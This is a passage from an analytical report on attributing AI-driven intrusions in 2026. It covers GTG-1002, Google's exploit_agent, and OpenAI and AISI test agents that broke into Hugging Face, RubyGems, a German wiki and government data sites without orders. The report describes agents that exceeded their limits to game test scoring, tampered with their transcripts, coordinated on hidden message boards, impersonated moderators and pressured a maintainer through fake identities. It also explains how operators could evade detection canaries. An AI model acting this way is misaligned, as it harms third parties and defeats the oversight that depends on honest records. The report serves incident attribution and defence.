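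Indicators would also have let outsiders compare the campaign with earlier operations that governments had attributed to China. The comparison could not prove that a state ordered the attack, but it would have given outsiders some way to test Anthropic's attribution. Anthropic may well be right about China, but for now the public has only its word for that, whereas the claim that people directed Claude is supported by a fairly detailed description of what they did.

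Anthropic took about ten days to establish the extent of the operation and published its findings roughly two months after it first noticed the activity. It has not said when in that period it became confident that a state was involved.

### What Google found on the exposed server

On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a more automated system, which Google calls exploit_agent. When a software company publishes a patch, the changes in the code can reveal which flaw the patch repairs. The system used several language models to watch for such changes in popular web software, work out the flaw and attack computers whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

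Google's researchers found an installation of exploit_agent on an exposed server. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the server also held victims' data, scripts for exploring networks and guessing passwords, and scripts for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a hacked website. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. The code contained comments in Russian, and a configuration file included an instruction to enter the keys for AI services there rather than in a chat.

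Google called the system fully automated because no person had to approve anything between finding a flaw and trying to exploit it. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst at Google, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case her team had identified in which an attacker used language models to automate finding the flaw, writing the attack and breaking in. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, a person had to approve each break-in beforehand.

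Otto writes that no human was in the loop at any stage of the intrusion, but the words he quotes from Google cover only "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The same server also held scripts for exploring a network after a break-in, but their presence does not show whether an agent or a person ran them. The stolen data does not, by itself, show which of the tools obtained it. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

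### What tied exploit_agent to people

A fully automated attack can still be directed by an operator. Somebody installed exploit_agent, gave it access to language models and left it to break into websites. Even if nobody approved the attack on a particular website, the operator had set the system up to make such attacks.

The configuration file is good evidence that a human was using the agent, because its instructions are addressed to a user who wants "auto-exploitation" and has to supply the keys for it. An agent that had started hacking on its own would have little need for such a file. The script that deleted rivals' webshells suggests that the attacker was competing for control of hacked websites, which is more typical of criminals than of spies.

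The choice of victims supports the same conclusion. Data on the server suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. A system that attacked every unpatched website it found would probably have collected victims in many countries and industries, so someone seems to have narrowed the search. This inference is weaker than the one from the configuration file because the data on one server may cover only part of the operation.

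The keys could in principle lead to a name, because a provider could look up the account behind each key, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. But exploit_agent could also use models running on the attackers' own computers. The account might also belong to another victim, if the attackers used a stolen key. Google found criminals stealing access to paid AI services and reselling it, and others running AI systems on companies' hijacked cloud accounts. Matthews reports that some of those companies faced more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

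### Why "Russian-speaking" is a weaker claim than "Russian"

Google attributed the operation to Russian speakers because of the comments in the code, but named no group or state. It published an image of some of the comments with translations. Information Age reports that a Russian speaker may have developed exploit_agent, operated it, or both. If the developer sold the system or somebody copied it, the operator might not know Russian.

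The comments are also easy to fake. An attacker who wants to look Russian can have a language model write comments in Russian within minutes. The false identity behind the Sony attack, by comparison, went back seven years. There is no known sign of forgery in exploit_agent, but the comments do little to rule it out.

Even if the comments are genuine, they do not connect the attack to the Russian government, because millions of people in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and other countries also speak Russian. A Russian intelligence unit and a gang of Russian-speaking criminals would both write comments in Russian, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. The ratio might even favour the criminals slightly, since an intelligence unit has more reason to tidy up its code. The comments are mainly evidence against suspects who do not speak Russian.

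Talos, Cisco's security research group, was similarly cautious about a group it calls UAT-10147, which it describes as Chinese-speaking. Talos found that the group used AI agents semi-autonomously and attacked servers in Brazil, Bolivia, Canada, Vietnam and China. The attacks in China would be harder to explain if the group worked for the Chinese government, though governments do sometimes hack targets at home.

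### Autonomy and traceability

People may leave traces whenever they help an agent, such as by renting its servers, paying for them, restarting it after defenders shut it down, or logging in to approve the next step. Investigators traced the Sony attack to Park Jin Hyok through human activity of this kind. An operator who wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to let the agent do more by itself, even with a particular attack in mind.

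GTG-1002 could have made its role harder to prove by removing the human approvals from its campaign. Anthropic's only evidence of human direction would then have been the choice of targets and the cover story. If the group had also switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, Anthropic would have had no logs. The victims would have seen a competent intrusion with no sign of human involvement, and it would have been hard to contradict an operator who claimed that nobody had ordered it.

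An absence of intercepted communications also becomes weaker evidence that a suspect did not order an attack. If operators routinely give an agent one order and then leave it alone, investigators who monitor their communications will intercept nothing before most attacks, whether or not anyone ordered them.

Agents can also expose their operators' files by mistake. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, investigated an agent that had accidentally done so by starting a file server in its own home directory. The researchers learned from the session logs and configuration files which model the attackers had mainly used. In another case, the security company CloudSEK found an operator's entire home directory open to the internet. The operator had assigned tasks to a group of agents over Telegram, and the agents then ran unattended and sent back stolen credentials and the keys to cryptocurrency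 wallets. Although the agents carried out the intrusions without people, the operators' own machines still held evidence of what they had ordered.

Such evidence varies in how much it shows about a particular victim. An instruction to an agent to attack a named company is close to proof that someone directed the attack on that company. Talos found a list of about 170,000 web addresses on the UAT-10147 attackers' server. The list shows that somebody wanted to break into websites, but a ministry that found its own address there could not conclude that anyone had singled it out.

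Google found that autonomous tools often leave recognisable traces, which helps defenders notice an attack. But these traces tend to identify the tool, and many people may be running the same one. For example, Google saw CAIRN and PentAGI, two open-source frameworks that anyone can download, in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. The date of an attack is also becoming less useful for narrowing the list of suspects, because so many people may go after the same flaw in the same week. Otto reports that after software developers patched two flaws on October 21, 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them broken and probably written by AI.

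The other drawback of autonomy is that the operator has less control. An agent that invents credentials and misjudges its findings may also break into the wrong network or do more damage than its operator wanted. Such mistakes matter less to a criminal looking for any unpatched website than to a government that wants to disable the fuel pumps at one naval base. The government may decide to have a person approve the last step, even though investigators could later find evidence of the approval.

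## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: the victim's logs and the developer's logs

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, while taking an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. Hugging Face had records of what the agents did on its machines, and OpenAI had records of what it had asked them to do. The companies did not realise that they were investigating the same agents until a week after the intrusion ended.

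### What Hugging Face could see

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11, using a malicious dataset. Over the weekend they stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal machines. Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. The company cut off the intruders' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

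Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, they reconstructed the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise and separated real damage from decoys, which Hugging Face estimates would usually take days. It had first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. A government that relied on hosted models could lose time in the same way during the first hours of an attack.

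Hugging Face concluded from the log that autonomous agents had carried out the whole intrusion. It thought the agents were using software built for security research, which was close to the truth, since they were taking a cybersecurity test. It did not know which model they ran on, and suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Both suggestions were wrong, because OpenAI had itself turned off some safeguards for the test, and about 95% of the agents ran on a research model it had never released.

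Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but named no suspect. According to The Decoder, the company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

### What OpenAI's staff had noticed

According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff saw warning signs weeks before the intrusion. Around May 26, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27, while agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software using one specified flaw, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that the run did not need to stop. After an outage, staff investigated again on July 5 and found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal software repository. They took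 the repository offline, replaced it and resumed the tests on July 7.

Staff had therefore linked the June activity to the right test, but they seem to have treated it as a problem inside OpenAI's network rather than a sign that the agents might attack another company. An internal team had noticed message board activity in May, but the people in charge of incident response did not yet know that agents in separate runs were leaving messages for each other. OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors its models' reasoning. It believes this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

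| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | | A team notices message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | | Staff trace suspicious scanning to ExploitGym and let the run continue |
| July 5 | | Staff find the break-in to the software repository |
| July 11–13 | Agents break in; Hugging Face cuts them off | ExploitGym runs continue |
| July 16 | Publishes its disclosure | |
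| July 17 | | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer |
| July 19 | | Responds to a new alert and begins stopping the test |
| July 20 | Recognises two of the credentials that OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files |
| July 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

On July 17 OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet suspect its own agents.

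The discovery was partly luck. The July 19 alert concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems and had not contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating the alert, staff examined files that agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

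### What showed that nobody had ordered the intrusion

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role in the intrusion. It described them as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Outsiders could not check this. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. Only OpenAI had the records needed to answer that question. On July 27, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stated without qualification that no human had directed the attack. Independent researchers did not start reading the agents' transcripts at OpenAI until July 29.

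Two of these researchers came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left on an improvised message board. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

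The task instructions are the best evidence of what the agents were ordered to do. They told each agent to break into its assigned target using the specified flaw, and warned that it would fail if it used any other approach. Attacking Hugging Face was plainly outside those instructions. Many agents recognised this in their reasoning, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." An agent ordered to attack Hugging Face would have had no reason to write that.

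The agents' motives also link the attack to the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which are probably impossible. OpenAI found that the unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the test was scored and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scoring was the main motive for roughly 60% and finding solutions or records for roughly 30%.

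In the first days, OpenAI's account mentioned only the solutions as a motive, even though the company had full access to its own logs. The correction does not affect the conclusion about orders, since both motives concern passing the test.

OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on July 17 is weaker evidence. An innocent operator might well send it, but a guilty one could easily send it as cover. The agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems are harder to reconcile with a secret plan.

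Some agents acted on orders from other agents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and others used commands such as HOLD and VETO to coordinate their work. Someone who had found only the message board could easily have mistaken this for a human chain of command. METR's researchers also had agents' transcripts, so they could trace messages back to the agents who wrote them. From a random sample of 100 messages, they estimated that the agents in those transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This makes it unlikely that a person was giving orders while posing as an agent.

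The transcripts were imperfect evidence. In about 7% of them, agents had tampered with the record in places, for example by making it show one command while they ran another. The cases METR found were small experiments, and the agents were trying to fool the test's automatic scoring. The researchers also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, supplied the transcripts and had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

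Even so, a cover-up would have required OpenAI to forge the reasoning of hundreds of agents and make it match Hugging Face's records, only to hide the theft of some test material. Almost certainly, nobody ordered the intrusion.

### Whether Hugging Face could have found out alone

Hugging Face might have traced the attack to OpenAI without help, because it had the name of an OpenAI server. METR also found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' requests as automated traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer, so its machines had innocent reasons to contact Hugging Face, and an outside hacker could have taken over one of them. The agents had also sent traffic through a computing environment they had hijacked from a customer of Modal, a cloud company, so investigators who followed the network addresses could have suspected that customer.

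Hugging Face had much less chance of learning whether anyone had given an order. The intruders had taken private files from CyberGym, another cybersecurity test, and had not touched the public models. A company that told its agents to steal test material would probably have left similar traces, so the likelihood ratio for an ordered theft over an undirected one is close to 1. Hugging Face had some of the agents' commands, because the agents had passed them to its machines through a public dataset on its site. But these were technical commands that the agents had written, and they did not include OpenAI's instructions.

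### Anthropic's past test runs and the AISI incident

A developer can also have the decisive records without knowing it. Anthropic discovered three intrusions among its 141,006 test runs only by searching its records afterward. That is about one intrusion per 47,000 runs, so staff who read a few hundred transcripts at random would almost certainly have missed all three.

Claude acted at least partly on the false belief that it was in a simulation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits and went ahead anyway. Both companies' agents acted without orders, but a victim would need to see their reasoning to tell a mistaken agent from one that had ignored its limits.

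The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered a similar problem while its tests were still running. On the morning of July 28, 2026, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions between July 25 and July 28, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

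The people running the open-source project could easily have taken this for a deliberate attack by humans. The agent had created several false identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve its changes. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code. If the project had traced the agent despite Tor, the trail would have led to the British government.

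AISI's records showed that staff had asked the agent to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network and had never told it to deceive anyone. But AISI's instructions set less clear limits than those in OpenAI's test. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and had not told them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task.

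A suspicious government could argue that such a loose order covered whatever the agent did. AISI has the better case, because a challenge on a simulated network does not call for deceiving real people. The other 112 runs also support AISI's case, since agents would probably have targeted outsiders more often if their instructions had called for it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the seven models AISI tested may have lacked the ability or persistence to try.

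### Using a canary to find the right session

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all found the relevant logs through their own alerts or searches. The protocol that Chocron and colleagues propose would let a victim start the search from outside, through an authority such as the police or a platform's abuse team. It works as follows:

1. The authority draws up a set of possible canaries that suit the agent's surroundings, and secretly picks some of them.
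2. It puts them in content that the agent is likely to read, such as a web page or a reply to one of its messages.
3. It notes when the agent reads the content.
4. It sends the canaries and a narrow time window to the provider.
5. The provider searches that window in its session logs for model calls that contain enough of the canaries, and identifies the matching session and account.

The narrow window keeps the search small, and using several canaries makes a coincidental match less likely. Suppose any one canary would appear by chance in one out of 1,000 unrelated sessions. If the canaries are independent, three would appear together in one out of a billion.

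The simplest canary is an exact string, which Chocron and colleagues call a lexical canary. Their example is a reference code, RMA-7T4Q19, in a customer support message. If the agent passes the message to its model unchanged, the code will appear in the provider's log. But an operator who expects this can have a program rewrite everything the agent reads before it reaches the model. "Your return RMA-7T4Q19 is approved" might become "the return was approved", and a search of the log for the code would find nothing.

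A semantic canary depends on meaning, so it can survive rewriting. On a web page it might be an unusual combination of subject, page type, layout and style, and in a phone call a combination of topic and tone. The combination should be rare, though each property may be common. The agent also needs these properties to do its job. If the operator's program removes the topic from a phone call, for example, the agent can no longer hold a sensible conversation.

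Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on real agents in communication, web and cyberattack settings. Exact strings gave near-perfect detection when operators did not try to hide. When operators did try, semantic canaries survived paraphrasing, and filtering or replacing the content made the operators' agents worse at the task. The tests also indicated that a provider could run such searches across a large commercial service.

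Hiding should hurt an agent's performance most when the agent needs most of what it reads, as in a long conversation. An agent looking for the network address of one fuel pump could discard nearly everything else and perform almost as well. A defender would then have to build the canary into the false addresses and equipment lists that the agent was searching.

The stolen credentials worked much like accidental exact-string canaries. They were unique, the agents had copied them, and Hugging Face and OpenAI could use them to match their records. If Hugging Face had sent the cancelled credentials to the large AI providers on July 13, OpenAI might have found its agents a week earlier. Hugging Face would have had to ask several companies, since it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI would also have had to search its internal test runs, which a system designed to identify customers'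 accounts could easily leave out.

The protocol also works only if the authority reaches the agent while it is still active and the provider has not yet deleted the log. A match identifies an account, which may belong to someone whose access key the attacker stole. The protocol does not cover operators who run a model on their own computers. To learn what they told an agent, investigators might have to seize the computer it ran on.

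When the search succeeds, the log should contain the operator's instructions to the model. If a third party took over the agent with a planted instruction, the log may contain that instruction too. It would not contain a conversation in which a general told an officer what to make the agent do.

### When a hostile state holds the logs

In the opening naval base example, the rival state would probably run the model itself or use a company that had to obey it. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider that keeps the request secret from the operator, so their protocol would not work in either case. The victim could still ask the rival for its logs, but would have to decide whether to believe them.

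If thousands of actions in the logs matched the victim's own records in time and content, the rival had almost certainly handed over the logs of the right session. But the order to attack might be a single sentence at the beginning, and the rival could replace that sentence without changing the actions. It would also have to rewrite any reasoning that referred to the order, though a language model could now do much of that quickly.

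An innocent state might also refuse to share its logs, because they could reveal other targets, secret tools or how it trains its models. OpenAI invited researchers in but kept some details out of their published report, citing the need to protect its intellectual property, and a military would have more to hide.

As an invented example, suppose an innocent rival state would hand over logs containing no order 30% of the time, and a guilty one would hand over forged logs containing no order 10% of the time. Receiving such logs would lower the probability that the state gave an order from 50% to 25%. If the state handed over nothing, the probability would rise only to about 56%, because most innocent states would also have refused.

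A state could make its logs more credible by regularly depositing hashes of them with a neutral country, starting before any incident. The hashes would not reveal the logs' contents. If the state later released a log, anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had edited it since the deposit. The state could still leave a session out of the deposits, or keep the real order to attack in a separate system.

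The victim might also have secret access to the rival's computers, as the NSA did in North Korea, and could copy the session log before anyone had a reason to alter it. That copy would be much better evidence than one the rival chose to release, but the victim might lose its access by showing the copy to allies.

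## RubyGems, a German wiki and an Australian health site: tracing agents from public records

In May and June 2026, AI agents also flooded a library of software packages, took over a nearly disused German wiki and tried to break into public data sites. Outsiders traced much of this activity to OpenAI using public packages, wiki edits and web archives, without seeing any session logs. It took them months to find the connection.

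### The flood of packages in May

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On May 11 and 12, new accounts submitted more than 2,000 packages to it. The maintainers closed sign-ups on May 12 and reopened them four days later. Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team called the submissions a "major malicious attack".

Security firms assumed that people were behind the attack. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations* attributed it to "threat actors" and suggested that they were targeting RubyGems itself rather than the programmers who use it. Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* described thousands of accounts under an attacker's control. The size of the attack was also unclear, as RubyGems removed more than 500 packages while Mend counted tens of thousands.

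The security company Socket examined some of the packages. On May 13, Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, described code that collected meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils and stored them in new packages. Most of this material was already public, so the motive for stealing it was unclear. Edwards considered four explanations: spam, a prototype worm, an automated scraper that used RubyGems for storage, and a deliberate test of how attackers could abuse a package library. Investigators later reached a conclusion close to the third.

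But Edwards also saw signs of a skilled human. One choice of command seemed to show "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and the three access keys looked like a precaution in case RubyGems cancelled one. These inferences would be sensible for a human programmer, but a language model can write competent Ruby without any experience of running attacks, and several keys might mean that several agents had each opened an account.

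The best clue to the operator was already visible in the package names, hundreds of which contained the letters "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, listed one of these packages as malicious on July 7 without naming an operator.

### How the wiki led investigators back to RubyGems

The connection to OpenAI emerged only after researchers found the agents elsewhere. In late August, according to Reuters, a group searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity found DSE Wiki, a German-language site for programmers. People had edited it about 20 times in the previous decade. On September 4, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI agents had left about 18,000 posts there and on related sites. OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents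 were its own.

Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that independent researchers had found more sites where the agents seemed to have posted messages and shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a volunteer group, the Swarmchasers, had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell who ran the agents. Most of the new sites had no known link to any company.

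Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, a member of the group, was the first to notice that the agents had probably used RubyGems too. On September 11, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) attributed the flood, which had begun 123 days earlier, to agents that OpenAI was running internally. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx had all worked on the wiki report too, so the two attributions come from largely the same people. On September 15, *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI was looking into the findings.

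Kitts and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about its role. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, saw two possible reasons, both bad. OpenAI might have failed to find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face intrusion gave it a reason to search them, or it might have found the attack and kept quiet.

### Weighing the RubyGems clues

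Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, which classed them as 100% AI-generated. They treat this as evidence that a swarm of agents was responsible, but not that the swarm was OpenAI's. It is fairly weak evidence even that agents were involved, because a human attacker can have a language model write the code. The result is about equally likely whether OpenAI or another company ran the agents, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

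The names are more informative. Besides the hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names, 15 gave "oai" as their author and another gave a Gmail address beginning with "openai". An impostor could have typed all of this in a few minutes, but one who wanted OpenAI to take the blame would presumably have made the link more obvious. Most of the names looked like "oaibx0092307", and security firms studied the packages in May without publicly connecting them to OpenAI.

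Even a name that isn't forged may not identify the operator. An agent may call itself an OpenAI agent because it runs on an OpenAI model, even if one of OpenAI's customers operates it. The names therefore help more to rule out other developers' models than to rule out customers. Agents also sometimes lie about who they are, as some on the wiki did when they impersonated its moderators.

Willison found the overlap in tasks and targets the most convincing clue, and The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the details. A smaller batch of packages from June had fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The May packages fetched different obscure public records, mainly from British councils, but of the same kind. The two groups also retrieved files in similar ways, and 1,397 packages mentioned a web service that the wiki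 agents had used heavily.

The June match is more exact than the May one but would have been easier to fake. By June 18, when the agents uploaded most of the June batch, an impostor could have read DSE Wiki and copied its list of files. Nobody could have copied from the wiki for the May flood, because the agents did not manage to post there until May 24. An impostor in early May would have needed inside knowledge of how OpenAI's agents worked, or a lot of luck.

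The overlap in files could also have arisen if another company's agents took their questions from the same published test as the wiki agents. The attribution also depends on the wiki agents being OpenAI's, which OpenAI has confirmed. The FBI's attribution of the Sony attack similarly depended on earlier attributions to North Korea. Together, the clues make it very likely that OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems.

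### What the wiki's records showed

The evidence from the wiki consisted of what the agents wrote and where the connections came from. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), the agents used 3,700 different names. tbreak reports that about half of the names suggested a link to OpenAI, and The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* gives "OpenAIResearcher" as an example. One model or one set of instructions could have produced all these names, so they are not independent clues.

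ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of the edits came from network addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI often uses Azure, but so do many other organisations, and anyone can rent a machine there. If OpenAI's agents almost always connected through Azure, and one in five other operators' agents did too, the likelihood ratio would be about 5. The addresses in the Sony case were much stronger evidence because the FBI said only North Koreans used them.

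The timing is harder to explain away. The wiki publishes the addresses of its visitors, and Von Arx and colleagues used them to compare the agents' activity with visits from OpenAI:

| Date (2026) | Agents | Visits from OpenAI-related addresses |
|---|---|---|
| May 24 | First successful edit on DSE Wiki | |
| June 16 | Activity jumps | |
| June 21 | | First visit |
| June 22 | Edits stop abruptly | |
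| June 26 | | 33 addresses visit in one day |
| July 1–2 | A final burst of edits | |

The visits alone would be weak evidence that OpenAI controlled the agents, because its staff might well have gone to look if strangers had filled a wiki with posts signed "OpenAIResearcher". The timing is stronger evidence, because the agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days and stopped the day after the first visit. As an invented example, suppose OpenAI's own agents would stop that soon half the time, while someone else's would happen to stop on that day one time in 30. The likelihood ratio would be 15, which would raise the probability that OpenAI controlled the agents from 50% to about 94%.

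An impostor could in theory have watched the public visitor log and stopped the agents when OpenAI appeared, but this would have taken patience. The wiki's moderator doesn't explain the stop either. Willison notes that a moderator had been cleaning up the posts as spam since June 2, yet the agents still made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. The nonprofit research lab Transluce later found that similar traffic to an unrelated web service collapsed on the same day, which a moderator of a German wiki could not have caused.

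However, a provider that shuts down a customer's account could produce the same pattern, and outsiders would find it difficult to distinguish this from a company stopping its own agents. The evidence that OpenAI was the operator as well as the model's developer was therefore weaker until OpenAI confirmed it.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the report before publication. Von Arx and colleagues pointed out that the August reports on the Hugging Face intrusion did not explicitly mention the wiki. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated, so the wiki would not have belonged in those reports. The researchers also thought a different group of agents had attacked Hugging Face.

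### A research task or a theft?

The wiki posts contained some of the questions the agents were trying to answer, so outsiders could read part of the task without access to OpenAI's instructions. The agents usually faced five questions in a row. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a long break, and then only about a minute for a follow-up. Many of the questions concerned official statistics, such as wages in a particular occupation. The agents used the wiki to pool answers and gain time.

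The posts fit a test of looking things up much better than an internal test of hacking ability, which is what Ars Technica said this probably was. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had assigned the agents a timed research task and meant them to read the internet without writing to it. The researchers could not tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

The same task would explain why somebody would fill RubyGems with council calendars. Anyone can download these calendars, so a thief would gain nothing by taking them, but an agent with a question about a council meeting would need them. The calendars are probably the strongest clue to the purpose of the flood. They puzzled investigators in May, who were looking for something worth stealing.

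Other evidence from RubyGems looks more like theft. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to exploit an unknown flaw to steal users' access keys, but could not tell whether the attempt had succeeded. Willison noticed that one agent had labelled its code a "malicious crawler". An investigator might take that label for a confession if a human had written it, but here it may only be a blunt description of how the program worked, since the agent wrote in the next few words that the code was collecting documents from Southwark council.

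The attempted thefts might have been another way to get answers, or to keep using RubyGems. Kitts and colleagues did not claim to know, because the reasoning that would explain the choice was in OpenAI's records. At Hugging Face, researchers read statements in which agents said they knew they were exceeding their instructions. Nobody outside OpenAI has published anything comparable for RubyGems. Most likely, OpenAI ordered the research and nobody directed the attacks, but the conclusion about the attacks depends on instructions that outsiders have not seen.

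### Australia, Data USA and New Mexico

On September 23, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published Transluce's analysis of about 30,000 records that might have come from agents. The records came from urlquery, a security service that opens web links and publishes what it finds. They included attempts to break into three providers of public data:

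- the University of New Mexico's digital library, on May 25 and 26
- Data USA, a website of American statistics, on May 28
- the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government body that publishes health statistics, on June 20 and 21

In each case the agents first tried to get the data by ordinary means. They then made a few hacking attempts, none of which appears to have worked. This order is evidence that their purpose was to get the data, since an intruder intent on breaking in would have had less reason to start by requesting a public table.

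Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and AIHW attempts directly to the wiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. Several wiki pages had "DataUSA" in their titles. On June 21, the second day of the AIHW attempt, an agent posted a request on the wiki for exact AIHW prescription figures for the state of Victoria. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own, so these links led to a known operator.

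They did not make the same direct link for New Mexico. The attempt there began a day after the agents' first successful edit on DSE Wiki, so the timing fits as well as it does for Data USA. But timing alone is weak evidence of who was responsible when many companies may be running agents in the same week. Leaving the case open was more careful than attributing it to OpenAI because the other two had been.

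Cable and colleagues also separated "higher confidence" evidence from "moderate confidence" evidence. They found clear signs of agents from March 6, when one tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and tried more elaborate methods each time it failed. Thousands of later requests used the same technique and sought data from many of the wiki agents' sources, and these requests fell sharply on the day activity on the wiki died down. The researchers were less confident that the same agents had made less sophisticated searches for theme park and Thai government data in November 2025.

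Each grade applies to a particular claim, so a reader can accept the March finding and doubt the November one. The grades mainly cover whether agents were active and whether they were the same agents, not what OpenAI had ordered.

On the day Transluce published, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' involvement. Cable and colleagues thought the announcement probably overlapped with the incident they had found. Albanese's claim went further, because the researchers had seen only failed attempts, though they had warned that successful ones might not appear in public records. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) also refers to an agent's access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

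### A question that matched a published test

A follow-up a week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), provided better evidence of the agents' purpose. It reported more than 200,000 requests that agents had sent to a US Department of Education website on June 17. A small part of this traffic was a crude, failed hacking attempt.

The requests matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a published Google test of how well AI systems find information online. It asks which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students who reported racial harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The agents had requested data on that kind of bullying in those four states for that school year, a combination that a thief or spy would be unlikely to want.

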